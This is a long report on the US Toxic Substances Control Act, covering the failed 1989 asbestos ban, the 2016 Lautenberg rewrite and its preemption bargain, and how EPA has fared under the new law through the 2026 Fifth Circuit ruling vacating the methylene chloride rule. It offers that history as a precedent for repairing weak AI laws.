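# The 2016 rewrite of the US Toxic Substances Control Act as a precedent for repairing weak AI laws

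## Why did the 1976 law leave most chemicals untested and unrestricted?

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed in 1976, is the main US law on industrial chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. It covers the substances used in solvents, plastics, insulation, brake linings and many other goods, while other laws cover pesticides, drugs, food, cosmetics and tobacco. TSCA worked badly for forty years. EPA ordered tests on few chemicals and restricted even fewer, and in 1991 a federal court threw out most of its ban on asbestos. Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Legislatures have now begun to pass the first laws written specifically for artificial intelligence, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and the history of TSCA bears on whether a legislature that starts with a weak law can repair it later.

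### EPA's powers under the 1976 act

The act treated existing chemicals differently from new ones. About 62,000 substances were already in commerce when EPA drew up its first inventory, and Congress grandfathered all of them, letting them stay on the market without any safety testing. Their makers did not have to show that they were safe, so EPA had to build a case against each one. Congress did declare in the act that companies that make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing safety data, but this was a statement of policy that gave them no general duty to do so.

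To make a company test an existing chemical, EPA had to issue a rule. It had to show that the available data were insufficient to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and that substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The risk requirement was circular, because evidence that a chemical may be dangerous usually comes from toxicity tests, which EPA lacked. The exposure option only partly solved this problem, because EPA then needed figures on emissions and workers' exposure that it could defend in court.

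A company that objects to an agency's rule can ask a federal court of appeals to set it aside. The judges examine the agency's legal authority, its procedure and the written record of evidence behind the rule, but they are not supposed to choose a policy of their own. Usually they ask only whether the agency acted arbitrarily. For TSCA rules, Congress set a stricter test by requiring "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole.

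The Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990) shows how much work it took EPA just to require testing of one very common chemical. Cumene is a liquid that factories turn into phenol and acetone. It was one of the fifty largest-volume chemicals in the country, and US plants made some 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984. In November of that year a committee of federal agencies recommended testing it. A year later EPA proposed a test rule based on both possible risk and exposure. The industry replied with negative test results and cast doubt on a study that EPA had used, and EPA dropped the finding of possible risk. The final rule, issued in July 1988, relied on exposure alone. In court the two sides disputed whether the plants leaked three million pounds of cumene into the air each year or 844,000. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas,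 Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted EPA's figure as a reasonable rough estimate but found no substantial evidence that the plants released cumene into water.

New chemicals faced only a weak review. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began production and submit any safety data it already had. The act prescribed no basic set of tests, so a company that had done no testing could file a notice without test results. If EPA did not act in time, production could start. To hold a chemical back, EPA again needed findings about risk or exposure, which it might have to base on very little data. Companies could also mark what they submitted as confidential, usually without having to justify the label at the time, and EPA could not share confidential data with state regulators.

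Section 6 of the act let EPA restrict existing chemicals that it already thought dangerous, with measures ranging from record-keeping and warning labels to limits on quantity and an outright ban. EPA could use these measures only against an "unreasonable risk", a phrase that Congress did not define. The agency had to consider the chemical's effects on health and the environment, but also its benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of a rule. It then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". Interested parties had a right to an oral hearing and, where material facts were in dispute, to cross-examination, neither of which is normal when a US agency writes a rule.

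The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found in the 2000s that EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 existing chemicals. In three decades, EPA had used section 6 to restrict five chemicals or groups of chemicals, GAO found. The five included PCBs, which Congress had singled out for control in the act itself, and asbestos.

### The asbestos rule

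Asbestos looked like the easiest case EPA could have picked. People who inhale this heat-resistant mineral fibre can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). Decades of studies of exposed workers had documented these harms, while for most chemicals EPA had only animal tests or nothing. Officials regarded asbestos as a test case for section 6.

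EPA announced in 1979 that it intended to regulate asbestos and issued the final rule in July 1989. Reformers later cited the ten years and the 45,000-page record as proof that no amount of analysis could satisfy the act. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, reconstructed the rulemaking from EPA's internal files and found that nearly seven of the ten years went to things other than analysis. From 1981 to 1983, EPA's leadership under President Reagan sought a voluntary phase-out instead of a rule. By 1984 the staff had drafted two rules, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules, refused to release them after the asbestos industry lobbied it. OMB wanted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, to deal with asbestos. It also wanted EPA to put a dollar value on the lives a ban would save,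 which many EPA officials opposed on principle.

A congressional investigation ended the deadlock, and EPA published a single proposal in January 1986. At the hearings that followed, twenty-five groups testified and EPA officials faced nine days of cross-examination. The hearings, public comment and revision took almost three years. The statute caused some of the delay, but some came from politics that a better statute might not have prevented.

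The final rule banned the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products, in three stages from 1990 to 1996. EPA estimated that it would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million depending on the price of substitutes. That is between $2.2 million ($450 million ÷ 202) and $5.4 million ($800 million ÷ 148) per life saved. EPA's 1983 guidelines valued a statistical life at $400,000 to $7 million, so the ban's average cost per life was not extravagant, but that average covered products that differed enormously.

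### *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*

Makers and users of asbestos products sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban and sent the matter back to EPA for further work (*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991). The court first decided how closely to review EPA's rule. EPA had argued that, in this kind of rulemaking, the "substantial evidence" standard was much the same as the usual test of arbitrariness. The court disagreed. Congress had expressly excluded the usual test from TSCA, it reasoned, and so must have wanted closer scrutiny.

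The main defect was that EPA never compared a ban with milder rules. It had compared only a world with no further regulation under TSCA and a world in which nobody manufactured asbestos. The five versions of a ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. It had also declined to use as its baseline a workplace with the best controls already available, which made the benefits of a ban look larger. In the court's view, Congress had not asked for zero risk. The least burdensome requirement obliged EPA to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only after showing that the milder one was inadequate. A total ban, the harshest option, could not survive if there was "any other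 regulation that would achieve an acceptable level of risk".

EPA had also refused to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes. The most likely substitute for asbestos-cement pipe was PVC pipe, and EPA conceded that the cancer risk from producing the two might be equivalent. For brakes, a study that EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not settle whether asbestos-free replacement parts would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. The court expected EPA to respond once opponents had produced credible evidence that a substitute was harmful, though not to test every substitute.

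EPA lost on the issue of notice because it adopted what it called analogous exposure estimates only after the hearings had closed, so nobody could comment on the method or question a witness about it. Where EPA had no exposure measurements for a job, it used those from a similar job. By EPA's account, this raised the number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168 (a discounted total that the opinion elsewhere gives as 148). For gaskets, it raised the number from 6.68 to 32.24. The gasket ban would cost $207 million to $263 million, which is $6 million to $8 million per life saved with the late estimates and $31 million to $39 million without them.

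The judges then criticised EPA's calculations, partly to guide a second attempt. Discounting converts a future amount into a present one by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly rate and t the number of years. EPA had presented some results with only the costs discounted and others with both costs and benefits discounted. The court insisted on discounting both, to keep the comparison fair, and accepted the rate of 3 percent. But it objected that EPA discounted benefits from the year of exposure, even though asbestos cancers appear decades later. At 3 percent, a death that occurs 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a death today, but EPA's method counts it as a full death if the exposure happens this year. Correcting the error would have made the ban look worse by reducing its estimated benefits.

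EPA counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, a span of thirteen years, and classed any later ones as unquantified benefits. When the cost of a particular ban looked too high, it cited those later lives in the ban's defense. The court said unquantified benefits could tip a close case but could not serve as a "trump card" against any cost. A twenty-year-old who started work at the time of the ruling would still have been at risk more than thirty years after EPA stopped counting, so the count left out much of the benefit the ban was meant to provide.

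The judges lost patience over the cost of each life saved. EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The ban on roof shingles would save 0.32 of a statistical life for $23 million to $34 million, or $72 million to $106 million per life. The court never said what cost per life would be acceptable, but it observed in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in thirteen years, over twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

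The court sided with EPA on some points. It upheld the agency's decisions to use TSCA for a hazard that crossed many industries and to treat all types of asbestos fibre alike. It also left in place the prohibition on new uses and on products already out of production by July 1989. It called EPA's work on brakes and other friction products, which accounted for most of the lives the ban was expected to save, impressive. It said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban on those products if evidence on substitutes and alternatives had not been missing.

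### Who was to blame

The law's weaknesses mostly predate the court ruling that is usually said to have gutted it, although EPA never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the 1976 text after that ruling. Grandfathering, the findings needed for a test rule and the lack of basic data on new chemicals all date from the original act. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a law-review note on the case (Nakayama, 1992), cites a count from 1990, the year before the ruling, showing that EPA had used TSCA to issue four rules reducing exposure to chemicals in fourteen years, including the one on asbestos.

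Nakayama defends the decision as the kind of review Congress had required. Legislators feared the economic power they were giving EPA, so they limited it with cross-examination, the substantial evidence test and the least burdensome requirement. The senator who sponsored the last of these said he did not want EPA to impose one control where less burdensome ones would be effective. Nakayama also rejects EPA's reason for not examining alternatives to a ban. The agency assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so only a dose of zero carries no risk. By that reasoning, EPA could ban any carcinogen, no matter how useful it was or how small the danger. Nakayama's argument seems right, and it means that a good part of the asbestos defeat follows from the statute's wording. The law required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate restriction, and EPA had not examined any restriction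 short of a ban.

Part of the opinion went beyond the act's wording. The court inferred from the order in which the act lists the restrictions that EPA had to start with the mildest and work upwards, though nothing in section 6 said so. The order is a poor guide to severity, because a power to prohibit a manner of commercial use comes fifth, below the milder requirements for warning labels and record-keeping. A House committee had written in 1976 that balancing costs and benefits did not require a formal analysis in money terms. The court agreed that Congress had not demanded a full-scale analysis, but still asked for costs and benefits at every step. Even Nakayama thought that a literal "least burdensome" test would "eviscerate" the act, since an opponent could always invent a rule slightly narrower than EPA's and argue that it would do almost as well. He suggested requiring only a "reasonable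 fit" between the aim and the restriction. The Supreme Court had settled on that standard for limits on commercial speech in 1989, after finding that a "least restrictive means" test was too heavy a burden on government.

Rothschild agrees that the court went too far on this point and on unquantified benefits, which are often all that EPA has for a poorly studied chemical. But she places most of the blame on EPA and the politics around it. She argues that the agency could have shown that the ban was worth its cost if it had counted properly. For the 1984 drafts, EPA had estimated that the ban would avoid 2,279 deaths, nearly all among workers in certain industries. Adding other fatal diseases and the general population raises the estimate to about 4,400. At $3.7 million per life, the average of the range in EPA's guidelines, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are $7.5 billion and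 the costs $5.8 billion.

This is persuasive for 1984 but less so for the rule EPA actually defended. By 1989 OSHA had tightened its workplace limits and manufacturers had abandoned several asbestos products, so the rule would save fewer lives. Rothschild values the 202 deaths it was expected to prevent at about $330 million, less than its $450 million cost. Her figure seems to use 1982 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap. She gets a clear surplus only by adding deaths among city dwellers, and the National Academy of Sciences report behind those numbers warned against treating them as definitive. A surplus for the whole rule also wouldn't justify every ban in it. To bring its cost down to $3.7 million per life saved, the pipe ban would have had to save between 35 and 61 people, and EPA had predicted three. Even if EPA had done its cost-benefit analysis well, a court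 that reviewed each product separately would probably have struck down some of the bans. The ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles was easier to defend, because safe substitutes were already in use and the judges came close to saying they would accept it.

After losing in the Fifth Circuit, EPA did not issue another asbestos ban until 2024. The court refused a rehearing before all its judges, and the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. Some senior officials wanted to redo the rule. E. Donald Elliott, then EPA's general counsel, considered the burden impossible if the opinion was taken literally, but he believed the judges really wanted some evidence that EPA had considered milder measures and had a reason for rejecting them. Rothschild found that EPA gave up on the rule out of exhaustion and lack of interest. The staff who had spent years on it were demoralised, and the political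 appointees above them saw companies abandoning asbestos faster than EPA could write another rule and preferred voluntary agreements. That decision was defensible for asbestos, since US consumption had already fallen below a third of its 1973 peak in the early 1980s.

EPA's decision not to issue a second rule weakened the act. Only another rule could have shown whether the courts would require the agency to evaluate every option, starting with the least burdensome, or would accept a reasonable comparison of three or four. Without that test, EPA assumed the strictest reading of the opinion. In 1994 its officials told GAO that they would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under section 6 again, because they believed they would have to analyse the costs and benefits of every product or use of a chemical, of which there could be a hundred or more. Congress did not repeal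 the least burdensome requirement until 2016.

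## What brought about the 2016 rewrite, and what did it change?

Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, introduced his first bill to rewrite TSCA in 2005, fourteen years after the asbestos ruling. Congress did not pass a rewrite until 2016, when it enacted the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The act passed after industry came to want a working federal programme for its own reasons, and after both parties accepted a trade that gave EPA more power over chemicals and the states less.

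### From the first bill to the final vote

Lautenberg introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses, according to *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee approved one of them, the Safe Chemicals Act of 2011, in July 2012. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's memorandum *Safe Chemicals Act of 2013*, the committee split along party lines, and Republicans objected to the vote because Lautenberg had earlier agreed to negotiate a joint bill with them. The bill never reached the Senate floor, and Lautenberg introduced the same text again in April 2013.

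Six weeks later he changed course. On 22 May 2013 he and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, announced a compromise bill, the Chemical Safety Improvement Act. *Major bipartisan bill to reform TSCA introduced in US Senate* (Kamalick, 2013) reported that the two senators had drafted it with input from the chemicals industry and environmentalists. A *Summary* by another law firm, Keller and Heckman, contrasted the bill with years of "one-sided attempts" at reform.

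Environmental groups disagreed about the compromise from the start. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which later supported the final law, called it a policy and political breakthrough in *A bipartisan path forward to reform U.S. chemical safety law* (2013), but also wanted significant changes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) credited the senators with working together, but titled its statement *Toxic Reform Bill Needs to be Improved to Protect Public* (2013).

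Lautenberg died shortly after he introduced the compromise. Tom Udall, a Democrat from New Mexico, took his place and spent nearly two years revising the bill with Vitter. They introduced the new version in March 2015 with seven more Democrats and eight more Republicans as co-sponsors. Few people expected it to pass, according to The New York Times in 2016, and both sides credited Udall when it did. Over one weekend in April 2015, Udall and three Democrats on the committee, Sheldon Whitehouse, Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker, negotiated changes that gave states more power to restrict chemicals, according to the Office of Senator Tom Udall. The committee, which had split along party lines in 2012, then approved the bill 15 to 5, with every Republican and four Democrats in favour.

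The House of Representatives passed its own bill in June 2015. The Senate passed Udall and Vitter's bill that December, and negotiators merged the two. Environmental Defense Fund's *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* gives the final votes as 403 to 12 in the House on 24 May 2016 and a voice vote in the Senate on 7 June. President Obama signed the act on 22 June 2016.

### Why industry agreed

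People usually name three pressures on the chemical industry: state laws, the European Union's REACH regulation, and customers who no longer trusted federal oversight. The evidence is much better for state laws than for the other two.

Under the 1976 act, federal law could displace a state's restriction on a chemical only after EPA had issued certain kinds of rule or order on that chemical. EPA seldom did, so state and local restrictions generally survived, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained during the debate. Because EPA could not restrict chemicals, it also could not shield manufacturers from state rules, and companies that sold nationwide faced a growing number of different ones. Marrapese and colleagues write that reform gained momentum as state chemical laws appeared and raised fears of a fragmented system.

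The negotiations support the same conclusion. Denison (2015), an EDF scientist who followed them closely, called preemption by far the most contentious issue in the debate. Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, wanted no preemption, while some in industry wanted federal law to displace all state chemical regulation from the day of enactment. The final law lets a manufacturer ask EPA to evaluate a chemical it makes, and requires EPA to prefer requests where state restrictions could significantly affect interstate commerce, health or the environment. Companies would have had little use for that preference if state laws had not been hurting them.

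REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year and to supply safety data, even for chemicals that have long been on the market. It may well have weakened the argument that testing was unaffordable, since American firms that sold in Europe had to help produce such data anyway. But the evidence that REACH helped cause the rewrite is mainly its timing, and that evidence is weak because Lautenberg's first bill came a year before the EU adopted the regulation. Congress also declined to copy REACH's central idea. The 2016 act lets EPA order tests to decide which chemicals to examine first, but forbids it to use that power to create "a minimum information requirement of broader applicability".

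The case that customers' distrust helped bring about the rewrite is weaker still. A manufacturer whose customers doubt that its products are safe has a reason to want a regulator they trust, which could explain why companies accepted a stronger EPA as well as preemption. This motive is plausible, but there is little evidence that it influenced votes. When the Senate passed its bill, Republicans advertised more practical benefits to business. In statements published by the Office of Senator Tom Udall, Vitter spoke of letting industries "remain innovative leaders", and James Inhofe, who chaired the committee, promised American companies a workable framework.

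Pressure from the states helps explain the long delay. A weak TSCA did the industry little harm in 1991, but by 2013 it left companies exposed to state rules and with something to gain from a federal agency that could act.

### The bargain over state law

Environmental groups obtained duties and deadlines for EPA. Industry obtained preemption of state restrictions, but only one chemical at a time, as Environmental Defense Fund's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) stresses. Under U.S. Congress' *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), a state may no longer restrict a chemical once EPA has issued an order finding that it presents no unreasonable risk, or once EPA's final rule restricting it has taken effect. Existing state restrictions are preempted too, unless an exception protects them. Preemption covers only the hazards and uses included in EPA's action,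 so a state may still regulate a use that EPA left out. States also may not demand test data that EPA has already required.

The more unusual provision pauses new state restrictions before EPA has reached a decision. When EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical (the hazards and uses it will examine), states lose the power to adopt new restrictions on those uses. They regain it when EPA publishes the evaluation or when the legal deadline for doing so passes, whichever comes first, so EPA cannot lengthen the pause by finishing late.

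Suppose EPA starts an evaluation in January 2030 and takes the full six months allowed to publish the scope. The pause begins in July 2030 and ends by January 2033, or by July 2033 if EPA uses its one extension. If the evaluation finds no unreasonable risk, EPA's order preempts state restrictions immediately. If it finds such a risk, states may legislate again until the federal rule takes effect, probably two years or more later. The rule then preempts the new state laws on the same uses, so a state has little reason to spend effort on a law that may last only a couple of years.

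The pause has exceptions. Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question* (2025) says the pause does not cover the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated under the new law, or evaluations that manufacturers request. States may keep enforcing restrictions they adopted before EPA published the scope. They may also apply for a waiver, which EPA must grant if the state had enacted or proposed its restriction by an early cut-off date. EPA must also grant one if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its measure would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause a violation of federal law. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state gets its waiver automatically. Waivers from permanent preemption are harder to get, because the state must show "compelling conditions" and EPA may still refuse.

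Congress also spared a good deal of state law altogether:

- restrictions on specific chemicals that states had adopted before 22 April 2016;
- any action, past or future, under a state law in force on 31 August 2003, a date that protects California's Proposition 65, the 1986 law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals;
- reporting and monitoring duties that federal law does not already impose;
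- most measures under state laws on air, water and waste;
- state rules identical to EPA's, with penalties no harsher than the federal ones;
- lawsuits for injury, death or damage to property.

Opponents objected mainly to the pause and to the loss of state authority after it. Boxer had co-sponsored a rival bill, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Amended Udall-Vitter TSCA Reform Bill Reaches Senate Floor* predicted that she would offer multiple amendments on the floor. The practical complaint was that a state might have to wait years for an agency with a forty-year record of not acting. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) replied that senators had narrowed the pause in April 2015 and that critics were still misdescribing it. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), by a group that campaigns for stricter chemical laws, says the act "unduly infringed"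 state authority but left enough for states to keep leading on many, if not most, chemicals.

The pause seems a smaller drawback than permanent preemption, since it is short, applies to a few dozen chemicals at most and has a generous waiver. Under permanent preemption, a weak federal rule, or a mistaken finding that a chemical is safe, can cancel a stronger state law, which EPA's inaction before 2016 did not do.

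### The old text and the new

The table compares the U.S. Code (2014), the official compilation of federal law before the rewrite, with the Code as amended. In the confidentiality row, the description of earlier practice draws on Marrapese and colleagues.

| Subject | Before 2016 | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | EPA "shall by rule require that testing be conducted", after findings on risk or exposure | EPA may act "by rule, order, or consent agreement", with no such finding when it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one |
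| New chemicals | Production may start after 90 days unless EPA intervenes; EPA "may issue a proposed order" | Production must wait for EPA's finding, such as "not likely to present an unreasonable risk"; where information is insufficient, EPA "shall issue an order" |
| Choice of existing chemicals | No general duty to review them | EPA must sort chemicals into high and low priority and have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way by December 2019 |
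| Deadlines | No general deadline to evaluate or restrict a chemical | Three years for an evaluation and two more for a final rule, with at most two years of extensions in total |
| Cost | Part of the judgement that a risk is "unreasonable" | EPA judges risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" and considers cost when it chooses restrictions |
| Strength of restrictions | Enough "to protect adequately against such risk using the least burdensome requirements" | Enough "so that the chemical substance or mixture no longer presents such risk" |
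| Confidentiality | Companies had to justify only a few kinds of claim, and EPA did not routinely check them | Companies must justify most claims in writing and renew them after ten years; EPA checks claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest |
| Fees | At most $2,500, or $100 for a small business | Fees to cover up to 25 percent of the main programme costs, with an initial ceiling of $25 million a year, plus extra for evaluations that manufacturers request |

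The rewrite increased EPA's control over new chemicals more than it first appears. Under the old text, a company could stop EPA's proposed order by filing objections, and EPA then had to ask a federal district court for an injunction. Congress deleted that procedure. EPA also used to need both a lack of information and a sign of possible risk or substantial exposure to issue an order. Congress changed that "and" to an "or", so a lack of information is now enough. If EPA misses the 90-day review deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still cannot start production.

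For existing chemicals, the act required EPA to begin ten evaluations within 180 days, choosing from the 90 candidates it had already listed in its 2014 Work Plan. Each time EPA finishes an evaluation that it chose to start, it must name at least one more high-priority chemical. Certain chemicals that are toxic, last a long time and build up in living things go to a rule without an evaluation.

The process is still slow. Sorting takes up to a year, evaluation takes three years and the rule takes two, for a total of six years, or eight with every extension. The rule may then allow up to five years before a ban begins. If EPA runs twenty evaluations at a time and each takes three years, it completes fewer than seven a year. At that pace, it would need more than thirteen years for the Work Plan alone, which covers only a tiny part of the inventory.

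The new section 6 also deals with most of what went wrong in the asbestos case. EPA no longer has to work through every milder option, but it must publish the costs, benefits and cost-effectiveness of its proposed rule and of "1 or more primary alternative regulatory actions", and take them into account as far as practicable. The rewrite removed the right to an oral hearing and cross-examination. EPA must also consider whether feasible and safer substitutes will be available when a ban takes effect. In another concession to industry, EPA must exempt replacement parts for complex goods designed before the rule, unless those parts contribute significantly to the risk. Replacement brakes had raised this problem before the Fifth Circuit.

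### What Congress left unrepaired

Congress kept the substantial evidence standard. Under the current U.S. Code, a court must set aside a section 6 rule if the rule, or the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, lacks substantial evidence "in the rulemaking record taken as a whole". Congress also gave EPA a faster way to require testing, by order, but applied the same strict standard to those orders and to orders on new chemicals. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, has since ruled against EPA over one test order.

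The law still does not define "unreasonable risk". Under the 1976 act, EPA could weigh harm against benefits and costs. In 2016 Congress removed cost from the decision about whether a risk is unreasonable. But it kept the word "unreasonable", which normally implies a comparison, without saying what EPA should compare the risk with. Congress required EPA to consider people at greater risk, such as infants, pregnant women and workers, but set no threshold, such as a maximum number of extra cancers per million people exposed.

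The act is also unclear about what the finding applies to. EPA must determine whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use", which could mean one finding for the whole chemical or a separate finding for each condition of use. The choice affects how much EPA has to prove and which uses it may restrict. Marrapese and colleagues list this among the questions still open in 2026, along with how free EPA is to leave uses out of an evaluation and how much weight it should give to protective measures in workplaces.

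EPA may still restrict a chemical only "to the extent necessary", a phrase from the 1976 text that Congress kept when it deleted the least burdensome requirement immediately after it. A company facing a ban can therefore argue that a strict exposure limit would remove the unreasonable risk just as well, which resembles the argument that defeated the asbestos rule. EPA is in a stronger position than before because a milder measure must now eliminate the unreasonable risk, not just provide adequate protection. But a court could still ask why EPA did not choose something less drastic. Congress also kept a general instruction, in the opening section of the U.S. Code chapter on TSCA, that EPA consider the "environmental, economic, and social impact" of its actions.

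EPA may charge fees only in years when Congress gives the chemicals programme at least as much from general funds as it did in 2014. This stops Congress from replacing general funding with fees, but it also means that a cut below the 2014 level would take away EPA's fee income too. The power to charge fees was set from the start to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, although the duties to evaluate and restrict chemicals have no end date.

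## Has the rewritten law worked?

The 2016 act made EPA more active, but the agency has missed most of its deadlines, and much of what it produced is in doubt. In 2024 EPA issued five rules restricting asbestos and four solvents, all of which it had evaluated under the new law. That matched its total for TSCA's first three decades. But by late 2026 the Fifth Circuit had vacated one of the five rules, and EPA was planning to revise at least two others.

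### Evaluations, reviews and tests

EPA named its first ten chemicals for evaluation on time, in December 2016. It finished evaluating methylene chloride in June 2020 and the other nine late, between then and January 2021. It also named twenty high-priority chemicals on time, in December 2019, but it had not finished evaluating any of them by June 2023, the latest date the law allowed. In October 2026 it was still publishing draft evaluations for two of the twenty, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*.

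By the start of 2026, EPA had completed roughly twenty evaluations, including a few that manufacturers had requested. The inventory lists about 86,000 substances, and companies actively make or import some 42,000 of them, so EPA has evaluated about one active substance in 2,000. The 2014 Work Plan, which lists about 90 chemicals, is a fairer yardstick because nobody expects EPA to evaluate every active substance. At the pace since 2016, about two evaluations a year, EPA would take 45 years to evaluate that many chemicals, compared with about thirteen if it met its deadlines.

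Reviews of new chemicals are late too. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten within the 90 days allowed. Companies must now wait for EPA's finding, so delays cost them money and give them a strong reason to want the law amended.

EPA has also had trouble using its new power to order tests. In 2022 it ordered manufacturers of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, one of the twenty high-priority chemicals, to test whether it harms bird reproduction. A trade association sued, and in *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024) the D.C. Circuit vacated the order. The court held that EPA had not supported its need for the test with substantial evidence, partly because the agency relied on material outside the public record. EPA can still issue orders, but for each one it must first show publicly why the existing information is inadequate, which takes up some of the time that orders were meant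 to save.

### How each administration changed the procedure

The 2016 act required EPA to issue a rule on how it would evaluate chemicals. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, EPA proposed to cover every condition of use. The final rule, issued under President Trump that July, let the agency leave some uses out and make a separate finding for each remaining use.

Environmental groups sued, and their lawyers at Earthjustice, in *Court Rules that EPA Unlawfully Evaluated Chemical Risks to Communities*, accused the administration of trying to "stack the deck in favor of chemical companies". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put off a decision on some of their claims, including the one about separate findings. But it held that EPA could not ignore products that remain in place after companies stop selling them, such as asbestos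 insulation in old buildings.

Under President Biden, EPA announced in 2021 that it would judge the risk of each chemical as a whole and would no longer assume that workers wear protective equipment. It reissued its findings for most of the first ten chemicals on that basis and wrote the approach into a new procedural rule in May 2024. In September 2025, during President Trump's second term, it proposed to return to separate findings for each use and to take protective equipment into account.

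These reversals are especially damaging because an evaluation and a rule together take at least five years, longer than a presidential term. EPA selected methylene chloride under Obama, evaluated it in Trump's first term, restricted it under Biden and had to defend the restriction in Trump's second term. Congress made the reversals possible by leaving open whether EPA must make one finding per chemical or several.

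### Methylene chloride from evaluation to rule

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers, adhesives and degreasers. Its vapour can kill within hours in a closed room, and long exposure can cause cancer. EPA published an assessment of its use in paint stripping in 2014. In 2019 the agency banned its sale for that use to consumers, but not to businesses. Environmental groups and a solvent makers' association both sued. Two mothers whose sons had died from the vapour joined the environmental groups' case, according to NRDC's *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*. The association argued that EPA had not considered costs adequately and that the ban would also hamper commercial users. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the association's challenge in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021).

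That rule relied on the older assessment. The full evaluation of June 2020 covered 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them. In 2022 EPA replaced those findings with a single determination that methylene chloride as a whole presents an unreasonable risk. Once the agency stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment, it counted 52 of the 53 uses as contributing to that risk.

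EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (May 2024) banned 40 uses of the chemical and allowed 13 under strict controls. For those 13, it limited methylene chloride in the air workers breathe to an average of 2 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours and 16 ppm over fifteen minutes. OSHA's workplace limits for the same periods are 25 ppm and 125 ppm.

The rule went only slightly further than the 2020 evaluation, which had cleared six uses. Even if all six were among the 40 uses that EPA later banned, the first Trump administration had already judged at least 34 of the banned uses an unreasonable risk. The new method therefore affected the list of bans less than the litigation suggests.

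Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the rule together with the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule was too weak. After the change of administration, EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case, but the court refused. In May 2025 EPA announced that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). These were the whole-chemical determination and the assumption about protective equipment, according to a list of pending cases, *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation* (2025).

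EPA still defended most of the rule at the hearing on 3 June 2025, but one judge called it "a very, very, very stringent regulation" (Borst 2025, *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule*). While the court deliberated, EPA extended the compliance dates for some of the businesses under the rule.

### Why the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule

On 15 September 2026 the court ruled unanimously for industry in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. It vacated the rule and the risk determination behind it, denied the Sierra Club's petition and sent the matter back to EPA. It found that "errors of law occurred and substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision" (quoted in Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

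EPA's main legal error was the whole-chemical determination. The agency had read the act's ambiguous wording as calling for a single risk determination for each chemical. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court held that EPA must judge each condition of use, so it cannot ban a use without evidence that this particular use is too dangerous.

The court's version keeps a harmless use from being banned because of other uses. EPA's version accounts better for people exposed to the same chemical in several ways, because two uses may each seem tolerable when the combined dose is not. When Congress rewrote the act in 2016, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now settle such questions themselves. Courts can therefore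 strike down EPA's rules over gaps that Congress could once leave to the agency.
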